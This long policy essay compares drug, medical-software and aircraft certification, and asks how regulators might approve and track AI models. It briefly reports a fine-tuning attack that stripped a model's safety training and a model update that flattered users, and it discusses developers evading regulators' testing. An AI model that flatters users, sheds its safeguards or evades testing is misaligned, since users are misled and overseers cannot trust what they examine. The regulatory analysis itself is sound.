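Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banks and drug companies need different kinds of regulation because their products become dangerous in different ways. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. But they write that a drug already made and shipped "cannot, under most circumstances, suddenly become riskier" because of what the company does. They think AI is more like banking.

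Heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines and used in surgery and dialysis, is a useful test of this claim. In late 2007 children receiving dialysis at a hospital in St. Louis had severe allergic reactions, which health officials traced to heparin from Baxter, the supplier of about half of the American market. Baxter recalled some batches in January 2008 and most of its remaining heparin in February. The FDA identified the contaminant as a chemically altered form of chondroitin sulphate, a much cheaper substance that behaved enough like heparin to pass the standard tests. By April 2008 the agency had received reports of 81 deaths among patients who had such reactions after taking heparin, though it could not establish that the drug had caused each one.

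The active ingredient came from a factory in Changzhou, China, owned by Baxter's supplier. The FDA had approved the factory as a source in 2004 without inspecting it, because staff confused it with another site with a similar name. When inspectors went there in February 2008, they found that the factory had poor control over where its raw materials came from. The contaminant probably entered the supply chain before the raw heparin reached the factory, and investigators never publicly established who had added it.

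The heparin case is consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan's literal claim, because the vials were already contaminated when Baxter shipped them. But the FDA had approved heparin as a continuing product, and new batches became dangerous even though the approved substance, use and label had not changed. Each batch's safety depended on how well Baxter and its suppliers controlled their work, so product approval could not replace continuing oversight of the firms.

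Overseeing the company alone would not have been enough either. An earlier inspection might have revealed the poor records in Changzhou, but would not necessarily have caught a contaminant that someone had added elsewhere. The FDA identified it through more advanced chemical analysis and called for new tests that could tell it apart from heparin. Drug regulators could add a test once they knew what to look for, but this is harder to do when the danger is an unexpected ability in an AI model.

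A company can also make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory by misleading doctors about it. In 2007 Purdue Frederick, the company behind the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding it. Its staff had told doctors that the drug was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. The pills were chemically unchanged, but doctors who believed these claims had reason to prescribe them more freely.

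Ball and Ramakrishnan are still right that AI developers usually have more power over a product after its release than drug companies do. A drug company cannot reformulate a pill in a patient's cupboard, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. Open-weight models are more like shipped drugs, except that their developers cannot recall them the way Baxter recalled its heparin.

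## Medical software: an attempt to approve the firm instead of each product

American law classifies software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, so the FDA regulates it. The maker can often change such software for every user at once. From 2017 to 2022 the FDA ran a pilot programme, Software Precertification, to see whether it could rely more on appraising the maker and less on reviewing each product. It concluded that existing law did not allow this. It now uses a narrower tool, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which it approves particular future changes to a particular device in advance.

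### Why device review did not suit software

Congress set up the present system in 1976. The riskiest devices generally need full premarket approval. Most moderate-risk devices need only "510(k) clearance", which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A device with no predicate can take the "De Novo" route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA then creates a category for it and sets special controls, which later devices in that category must also meet. A maker that significantly changes its device may need another FDA review.

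In *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA estimated that hardware makers modify their devices every few months to years, while software developers modify their products every few weeks to months. It feared that the old process would keep improvements from patients, including quick repairs of faults. It also doubted that reviewers could judge software from its code alone, because software often affects patients indirectly.

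### How precertification would have worked

The FDA launched the pilot in July 2017 and picked nine companies from 103 applicants that September (Brennan 2017, *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot*). They were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Officials then spent two days at each company looking for habits that might explain good software, according to RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health*.

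The FDA published its full design in January 2019, limited at first to software that works without being part of a physical device. A company, or a business unit whose boundaries the company itself chose, would undergo an "excellence appraisal" lasting two to five days. The appraisers would interview staff, examine how the firm had built some of its products and look at the measurements it used to run itself. They would judge it on five qualities:

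| Quality | What the firm had to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Product quality | Sound development, testing and maintenance |
| Patient safety | Attention to patients' safety in every decision |
| Clinical responsibility | Responsible clinical evaluation, with suitable labels and designs that people can use correctly |
| Cybersecurity responsibility | Active work with others to find and fix security problems |
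| Proactive culture | Monitoring of products in use, and learning from the results |

A firm that showed all five would receive Level 1 precertification if it had little experience selling and maintaining products, and Level 2 if it had a proven record.

The amount of review a product needed would depend on the firm's level and the product's risk. The FDA planned to sort software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by how much a medical decision depended on the software. A program that diagnosed a life-threatening illness would need a streamlined review before its launch and before any major change, whatever the firm's level. A program that gave doctors background information about a minor condition would need no review. For some products in between, a Level 1 firm would need a review and a Level 2 firm would not. Precertified firms could make minor changes to any of their software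 without review.

The streamlined review would leave out documents meant mainly to show that the firm developed software in an orderly way, since the appraisal would already have covered that. Reviewers would still examine the clinical algorithm, the evidence that it worked, the hazards and security threats specific to the product, and its instructions. They might do so through a live demonstration or direct access to the test logs.

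After launch, the firm would track patients' health outcomes, users' experience and the software's accuracy, reliability and security, and share summaries with the FDA. The FDA gave the example of a program that marks suspected disease on medical images. If radiologists began rejecting more of its findings, the maker would look for the fault, correct it and show the FDA that the trend had reversed. Recurring safety problems, a reorganisation, a merger or a move into a new area of medicine could lead to a new appraisal. Changes of ownership were a realistic concern, because Google bought Fitbit, one of the nine participants, in January 2021.

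Some in the industry were wary. A critic quoted in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program* said the plan would give companies faster approvals in exchange for more FDA authority over them.

### What the FDA concluded in 2022

Every real product in the pilot still went through the FDA's usual process. To test the new route, FDA staff appraised the participating companies, assembled mock applications as if precertification existed, and compared them with ordinary reviews. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA judged the pilot's design impractical under its existing powers and asked for new legislation.

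Several of the obstacles were legal. The FDA could not demand more information from participants than existing law required, so it depended on what they volunteered. It kept the group to nine because a federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. It also had to confine the tests to the De Novo route, and firms offered few suitable products. Even there, it was hard to give a privilege to a firm because device law attaches its rules to types of product. Special controls written for an appraised firm's product would also have applied to every equivalent product, including those of competitors the FDA had never appraised.

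Other difficulties would have remained under any law. The companies developed software in different ways and supplied different kinds of information, so the FDA struggled to develop a consistent method. It collected 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. But it had deliberately begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, and it found the results too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers also disliked medium-length summaries of an appraisal because these left them with more questions than answers. They wanted either a simple statement that the firm had passed or a detailed report.

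The FDA found appraisals useful. Officials learned more from measurements showing that a firm's processes kept working over time than from the firm's written procedures, and some of what they learned applied to all of its products. However, the FDA found that an appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those checks were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It was not yet ready to say which low-risk devices could rely on an appraisal alone. This was a retreat from the 2019 design, under which Level 2 firms could have released some moderate-risk software without any review. The FDA now envisaged a route to market, alongside the existing ones, in which appraisals would shorten product reviews and make some unnecessary.

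The pilot is limited evidence either way. The nine companies were chosen from a larger group of volunteers, so they were probably more cooperative than the industry as a whole. The FDA also assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software and did not set out to test this. It had not planned to award precertification levels during the tests, so it could not compare the products of higher- and lower-rated firms. A regulator that wanted to give well-run AI developers lighter model reviews would need that comparison to know whether a good appraisal predicts safer models.

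### Approving a range of changes in advance

On 29 December 2022, three months after the FDA's report, Congress enacted a law that kept approval attached to the product but allowed it to cover future changes, rather than creating a precertification system. The FDA explains in *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) that the new section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave it express authority to authorise predetermined change control plans. The maker does not need to submit another application for a change consistent with the authorised plan, but any other change is subject to the ordinary rules.

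The U.S. Code sets several conditions. The device must be safe and effective even without the planned changes, so a maker cannot offer a plan as a promise to fix an inadequate product later. A device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changed versions, require suitable labelling, and require the maker to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Another company that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, modifications that no official had examined could become the standard for new products.

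For devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the FDA expects in a plan. It has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their likely effects.

In slides on its draft guidance for devices in general, the FDA adds that the tests should have acceptance criteria fixed in advance. In the same draft, it discourages companies from listing every change they might make. According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the FDA wants "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

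The FDA authorised Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, through the De Novo route, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). The developers could not use the same patients' data for both retraining and the final test. Before release, they also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. The FDA did not have to review the update because it had already agreed to the tests.

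Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Devices from American companies were about twice as likely to have one as devices from foreign companies (17 of 71, against 11 of 97). Companies seem to have a considerable incentive to use plans, since the median device waited 151 days for 510(k) clearance and 372 days for De Novo authorisation, though an update to an existing device may go faster. Almarie and colleagues suggest that the FDA's expectations were still new and that manufacturers were unsure how to meet them. Their count does not show how many companies later changed a device under a plan.

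### What would carry over to AI models

The most useful feature for AI, as with the FDA's protocols for changes in drug manufacturing, is that the regulator approves the tests in advance. A frontier developer and its regulator might agree that the developer could retrain a model on new data or replace a filter if the result passed a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities and safeguard strength. It matters that the pass mark is set early, because a company that wants to release an update has a reason to choose easy tests, much as Silicon Valley Bank's managers chose convenient assumptions for their interest-rate model.

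A regulator could also apply the principle behind the predicate rule by comparing every new version of a model with the one it originally examined. If it compared each version only with the previous one, small increases in risk could add up without any single update looking serious.

Change control plans work less well when nobody can predict what a change will do. More training may make Fibresolve better or worse at diagnosing lung disease, but will not give it an unrelated skill. Training a general-purpose model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers. General-purpose models are also harder to test. Fibresolve's developers had to show that it could still diagnose lung disease, which they could measure on patients whose diagnoses doctors already knew. The developer of a general-purpose model would often have to show that it *cannot* do something, and a model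 may fail a test only because the testers used it unskilfully. Change control plans therefore suit modest updates better than new generations of models. A regulator would also have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

The largest difference between a medical device and a general-purpose AI model is that the device has a stated intended use. The FDA's risk categories depended on it, because officials had to know what the software was for before they could judge how serious a patient's condition was or how much a decision relied on the software. The lack of a stated use for general-purpose models would hamper this approach as much as one copied from drug law. Even medical devices are sometimes described as doing more than their authorised uses cover. In an earlier review cited by Almarie and colleagues, this was true of nearly one-fifth of AI devices on the American market.

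Appraising firms may be easier in AI than in medical software because there are so few frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten, about as many as the FDA had in its pilot, so a regulator could study nearly all of them closely. It would still need common measures, which the FDA lacked when it began its appraisals. The FDA also proposed letting companies define the unit to be appraised. An AI regulator should be wary of this, because a developer could put forward the team that runs its public products and leave out the researchers who use its newest models internally. A change control plan modelled on the FDA's would not fill that gap, because the FDA authorises a plan along with a product that the maker wants to sell, and models used only internally might not be covered.

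## Aircraft certification: separate approvals for design, factory and operator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both airliners and the companies that build and fly them, with separate certificates for an aircraft's design, the manufacturer's production system, each finished aircraft and the airline. When something goes wrong, the FAA can act against whichever of these is at fault. It also lets manufacturers' own employees make many of the findings behind these certificates. Two failures at Boeing have tested both the separate certificates and this delegation.

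### The four certificates

| Certificate | What the FAA judges | Who holds it | How the holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Whether the design meets the safety standards for that kind of aircraft | The company responsible for the design | The FAA suspends or revokes it, which can ground every aircraft of that type |
| Production certificate | Whether the quality system can reliably produce aircraft that match the approved design | The manufacturer, which cannot transfer it | The FAA suspends or revokes it |
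| Airworthiness certificate | Whether one particular aircraft matches its approved design and is in a safe condition | The aircraft's owner; it passes to the next owner on sale | It lapses if the owner neglects required maintenance; the FAA can also suspend or revoke it |
| Operator certificate | Whether the airline has the staff, procedures and equipment to fly safely | The airline | The FAA suspends or revokes it |

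For a new design, the FAA and the company first settle the *certification basis*, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most come from standing regulations and are very specific. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for adapting FAA procedures to AI, quotes one that requires a twin-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the runway. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32. The company then carries out an agreed programme of tests, and FAA pilots make some flights to check the results.

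The FAA seldom suspends a type certificate, because it can usually order owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type through an *airworthiness directive*. It did suspend the DC-10's certificate for about five weeks in 1979, after an engine broke off during take-off in Chicago and 273 people died. Investigators traced the damage mainly to the airline's maintenance methods.

Production certificates resemble the manufacturing rules for drugs. The FAA examines how the company controls its drawings and suppliers, inspects its work and handles faulty parts. Each aircraft still needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA (2026) describes as the last stage of the production process.

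An airline must show that it has suitable managers, manuals, maintenance and training, and usually has to make demonstration flights without paying passengers. The FAA then lists which aircraft the airline may fly and where. After a ValuJet DC-9 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, the airline stopped flying for more than three months under an agreement with the FAA. Other airlines kept flying DC-9s, because the FAA's concerns were with ValuJet and its supervision of maintenance contractors.

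### Changing an approved design

Many new airliners are revised versions of older ones. A manufacturer can change its own design through an *amended type certificate*. Another company that wants to alter the aircraft, for instance to turn it into a freighter, needs a *supplemental type certificate*. When the FAA (2000) rewrote its procedures for both, it cited a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more repeated changes to approved ones. Without new procedures, manufacturers could have kept building aircraft to the standards of an earlier generation.

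The resulting *changed product rule*, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards in force on the date of application. The applicant can rely on older standards in some cases, such as when the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or when the newest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The FAA must consider each change together with earlier ones, which makes it harder for a company to present a major redesign as a series of small adjustments.

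Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company needs a new certificate only if a change to its aircraft is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again. The threshold is high enough that in 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 8, with new engines and new flight-control software, as an amendment to the certificate it issued for the original 737 in 1967.

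### How a manufacturer's own staff make findings for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so it lets firms' own staff make approval findings on its behalf, an arrangement called *delegation*. The main programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), can cover functions in engineering, manufacturing, operations, airworthiness and maintenance, according to the FAA's *AC ODA Policy External FAQs*.

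A company applies by describing the functions it wants to perform, how its unit would fit into the organisation and the procedures it would follow. The FAA can grant the authorisation only if the company qualifies and the delegation is needed, according to the eCFR. The company then sets up an ODA unit, and its senior managers sign a memorandum accepting their obligations, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. Unit members stay on the company's payroll but make findings with the FAA's authority.

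The company chooses the members of its ODA unit. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and supervise them directly, but when Boeing received its ODA in 2009, its managers took over the selection. Congress partly reversed this change. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* has required FAA approval for each person an aircraft designer selects.

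The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, including whether to grant an exemption or impose a special condition. It also chooses which findings to reserve on each project, and unit members may not issue a certificate until the FAA has made those findings. It can delegate more findings as the project goes on.

FAA inspectors may examine an ODA holder's facilities, procedures and records at any time, and the company must audit its own unit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of an ODA Holder* (2024) requires the company to give unit members enough authority and to keep other duties or interference from affecting their work. In 2022 the FAA added instructions on interference, meant to let unit members speak freely to FAA staff. The FAA's current *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025) replaced its 2013 order in March 2026. If an ODA unit performs badly, the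 FAA can withdraw one function or end the whole authorisation. It has kept Boeing on short renewals, of three years in 2022 and another three in May 2025.

### The 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had equipped the MAX with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because its larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes false readings made it automatically push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

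A panel of international regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further than originally planned, but the FAA had received information about it in fragments. The panel also criticised the changed product rule. Reviewers who concentrated on the change and the areas it affected could miss how several changes worked together and how pilots would respond to them.

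Delegation made these gaps harder to spot. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw a unit of roughly 1,500 people. In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Four members of Boeing's unit knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the unit members who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

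Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a modest change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training. In 2014, Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from a requirement for crew alerts, which Salvador cites as an example of how an applicant can get around part of a certification basis.

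Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Besides the aircraft's design, these included a sensor that a repair shop had badly calibrated and the airline's failure to ground the aircraft after similar trouble on its previous flight. Better maintenance might have prevented that crash, but every other MAX would still have had the same dangerous software.

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it return in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare readings from two sensors and limited how often it could act. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. China, the first country to ground the aircraft, did not let it resume flying until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive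 the FAA. Most of the money compensated airlines and the victims' families.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Besides giving the FAA its say over new ODA members, the act:

- made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with members' work;
- required companies to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command;
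- barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical systems until it had checked the company's assumptions about how people would react;
- ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks.

These reforms treat the crashes as a failure of both the design review and the firm, but they did not remove every conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel that the act created reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

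The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 did not comply and were still awaiting approval. The old type certificate that Boeing was extending had become so valuable that Congress changed the law as the deadline arrived to exempt both aircraft, in return for other safety improvements. The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

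### The door plug blowout

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The plug was a panel that filled an opening for an emergency exit the airline did not need. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

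Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody recorded its removal, as required, so nothing prompted an inspection after workers closed it. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA for failing to act effectively on repeated problems with how Boeing recorded the removal of parts.

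This was a production failure, and it happened even though the FAA had taken back powers it had delegated to Boeing. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA staff certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2023. By then, wall panels and insulation hid the place where the bolts should have been. An official who checks only the finished product depends on the factory's records for anything no longer visible.

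The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft and let them fly again once airlines had inspected them. It also limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, which Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls an unprecedented measure. The cap left the type and production certificates in force but kept the company from increasing MAX production until it had improved its work, much as the Federal Reserve's order had restricted Wells Fargo's growth.

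In October 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 MAX jets a month. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes this as lifting the cap, while the Spokesman-Review describes output as capped at 42. Either way, Boeing went through another FAA review before the FAA approved 47 a month in May 2026. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said its main MAX factory could not reach 57 a month with its current safety and quality processes, so the company was opening another line.

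The effect of the cap itself is hard to judge, because Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, when it slowed its production lines and then faced a strike. By September 2026, slow wing production was delaying its efforts to stabilize output at 47 a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Still, requiring approval for each increase gave the FAA repeated chances to inspect Boeing while the company wanted its permission.

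The FAA also gradually returned the power to issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing's unit and FAA inspectors issued them on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months of data, the FAA found comparable production quality whichever group issued the certificates, and it returned the whole job to Boeing on 20 July 2026. Alternating is a useful way to test a delegate because both groups examine aircraft from the same factories. But the comparison could not reveal faults that both groups missed, and it did not test the unit's judgement about new designs, which had failed in the case of MCAS.

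### Applying the layers to AI

Salvador proposes a federal AI agency that would approve individual models in much the same way. The process would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. Before training, the developer would submit the design, the training schedule, its safety and security measures, and predictions of the model's performance at several points during training. If the model far exceeded those predictions, the regulator could require stronger protections or pause the training.

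While training continued, the regulator would write a certification basis and the developer would plan tests for each requirement. The regulator would have full access to the finished model so it could repeat some of those tests and add its own. An approved model would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could offer it, with instructions for monitoring it afterwards. Mark and Scher also think the FAA process is a useful pattern for approving AI models.

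Salvador's scheme concentrates on the model and leaves out downstream applications, though it would also certify the data centres that train and run models. The full set of aviation layers would extend further:

| Aviation certificate | Closest AI counterpart | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The model | Its dangerous abilities, and how it behaves under test |
| Production | The developer's training and security process | Control of the weights, testing methods, records of changes |
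| Airworthiness | The system that users reach | Whether its weights, scaffold and safeguards match the approved combination |
| Operator | The business customer | Its purpose, staff and controls on access |

Separating the layers would help a regulator choose a remedy. If a developer turned off a filter during a repair and forgot to turn it back on, the model could still be the one officials had tested, and the fault would lie in the developer's process, as it did with the missing bolts. The regulator could order the developer to restore the filter and inspect how it handled other changes. If testing had missed a dangerous ability in the model itself, every product built on it could need attention.

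The comparison is weakest for the certification basis. Aviation regulators can write a precise rule about climb gradients because they know what the aircraft has to do and can measure whether it does it. For AI, Salvador classes choosing a comprehensive set of requirements, and tests that prove a model meets them, as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on them. He also cites the safety of American commercial aviation, with only two deaths since 2010, as evidence for the approach. That count excluded the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of an aircraft type the FAA had approved, and a collision near Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 more.

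The changed product rule would be especially hard to copy. It works best when engineers can tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects, though engineers still overlooked important effects of MCAS. Further training can adjust weights throughout a model, so there may be no part that a regulator can safely treat as unchanged. If the model were altered during the approval process, Salvador would have the developer repeat a large representative sample of the tests. After approval, he would usually let the model stay in use while the developer notified the regulator of safety-related training and repeated some tests if the changes were significant. This is more practical than restarting the approval process, but a sample of old tests might not reveal a new ability.

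Production certificates address a problem that AI mostly lacks. Two aircraft from the same line can differ, as the Alaska Airlines case showed, whereas a developer can copy a set of weights exactly. The developer's process still matters, partly because a thief who copies the weights has a working model, while a thief with an aircraft's drawings still needs a factory. Salvador therefore makes security part of the approval before training, so that a developer cannot create a valuable model in a place that is easy to break into.

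Airworthiness checks might transfer better, because software can compare the weights and settings in use with the approved versions. But the regulator would need access to the system the developer actually runs. Salvador warns that a developer could submit one model for testing and offer another to the public. Developers also change scaffolds and safeguards much more often than airlines modify aircraft, so the regulator would have to automate or delegate most of the checks.

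Operator certificates would be impractical for most AI customers. The FAA certifies a limited number of airlines, which all do broadly similar and dangerous work. A popular AI model may have millions of users and a great many business customers, most of whom use it for harmless work. A regulator could require certificates only from customers who want weaker safeguards or access to especially dangerous abilities, such as laboratories that study pathogens. Even that requirement would be hard to enforce for open-weight models.

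Regulators will probably delegate work to developers' employees under any system, since those employees know the models best and already run most of the tests. Private auditors could take over some of this work, though officials would still have to judge whether to trust them. The MAX case suggests that the regulator should not delegate findings about new abilities or the developer's central assumptions, and that it needs enough skilled staff to notice when the developer has changed something important. It could also test a delegated team as the FAA tested Boeing's unit, by having officials and the developer's staff separately examine comparable models.

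A manufacturer also needs an experimental certificate or similar authorisation to test-fly an unapproved aircraft, and the FAA can restrict who is on board and where it flies. A similar permission for AI could let a developer use an unapproved model internally for research, under stated limits, before offering it to anyone else. Enforcement would be much harder than in aviation, because people can see an aircraft take off, while a developer could run an unapproved model in its own data centre without anyone outside noticing. Salvador also counts this among the deep challenges, and he would protect whistleblowers partly for that reason.

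## What counts as one AI model

A regulator that approves AI models needs a way to tell whether the model a company runs today is the same one officials examined last year. The FAA decides this for an aircraft by asking which parts a change affects, and the FDA compares a revised drug with the formula and manufacturing process on file. AI developers can alter a model in many more ways, often within days, with or without changing its name.

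### Training after release

A developer can keep training a model after releasing it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model under the same name that October. It reported that the upgraded model repaired 49 per cent of the real software faults in a standard test, up from 33.4 per cent. OpenAI also kept the name GPT-4o when it updated that model in ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

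Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training, but it can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples they had written for the purpose, for less than 20 cents. The model then answered many harmful requests it had refused before.

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the parent. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and six smaller ones, which it made by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. DeepSeek reported that the strongest of the six scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which has about 20 times as many weights. All six have "R1" in their names, but none contains R1's weights.

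Size is a poor guide to a model's abilities, even within one family. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller, cheaper o1-mini on the same day. By OpenAI's figures, o1-mini scored 70 per cent on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad and o1-preview about 45 per cent, though o1-mini was weaker in factual knowledge outside science and mathematics. An official who had examined o1-preview and assumed that o1-mini was a weaker version of it would have underestimated o1-mini's ability in mathematics.

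*Continual learning*, in which a model updates its own weights as it works, would make the problem harder. The weights of most current models stay fixed between releases, and a system that seems to remember its user usually stores notes as text and feeds them back to the model. Researchers are trying to build models that learn continually. If they succeed, two customers who start with the same model could end up with different ones, and officials would have no finished version to test. Under the European Union's AI Act, systems in high-risk uses that keep learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the company described in the original one. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plans and would suit general-purpose models no better.

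### The same weights in different software

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize, an organisation that designs puzzle tests for AI, scored it on the same day. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

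The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the "reasoning effort", which controls how much thinking a model does before it acts.

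| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a large difference only in the Standard harness, where its effect was irregular, since low effort scored worse than none. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper than the 62.7 per cent run, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

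Neither figure measures the model alone. ARC Prize publishes both because the Standard harness allows a comparison of companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter gives an idea of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. People easily confuse the two. TNW found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored with the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of Sol's low score to testing it without retained reasoning or condensed conversations. Some of the apparent improvement from Sol to Astra therefore came from software, though three times 7.8 per cent would still be far below Astra's score in either harness.

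Companies that had no part in training a model can also build scaffolds for it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Strands Agents' own harness, compared with an existing score of 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents was advertising its own product, so the claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's runs. If it is roughly right, Strands Agents more than tripled the model's score without changing its weights.

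One set of games is limited evidence. The games are long and depend on remembering earlier events, which these harness features help with, so the effect would probably be smaller on short questions. However, breaking into a computer network is also a long task that depends on memory. A regulator testing for dangerous abilities would learn only what a model could do with the harnesses available at the time, and someone might build a better one the next month.

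A scaffold can also run several copies of a model together. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, released in July 2025, ran several copies of Grok 4 on the same question and had them compare answers, and xAI sold it as a more capable product. Copies can also divide up a long job. Evaluators who test a single copy may learn little about what a customer could do with hundreds.

### Two names for one model

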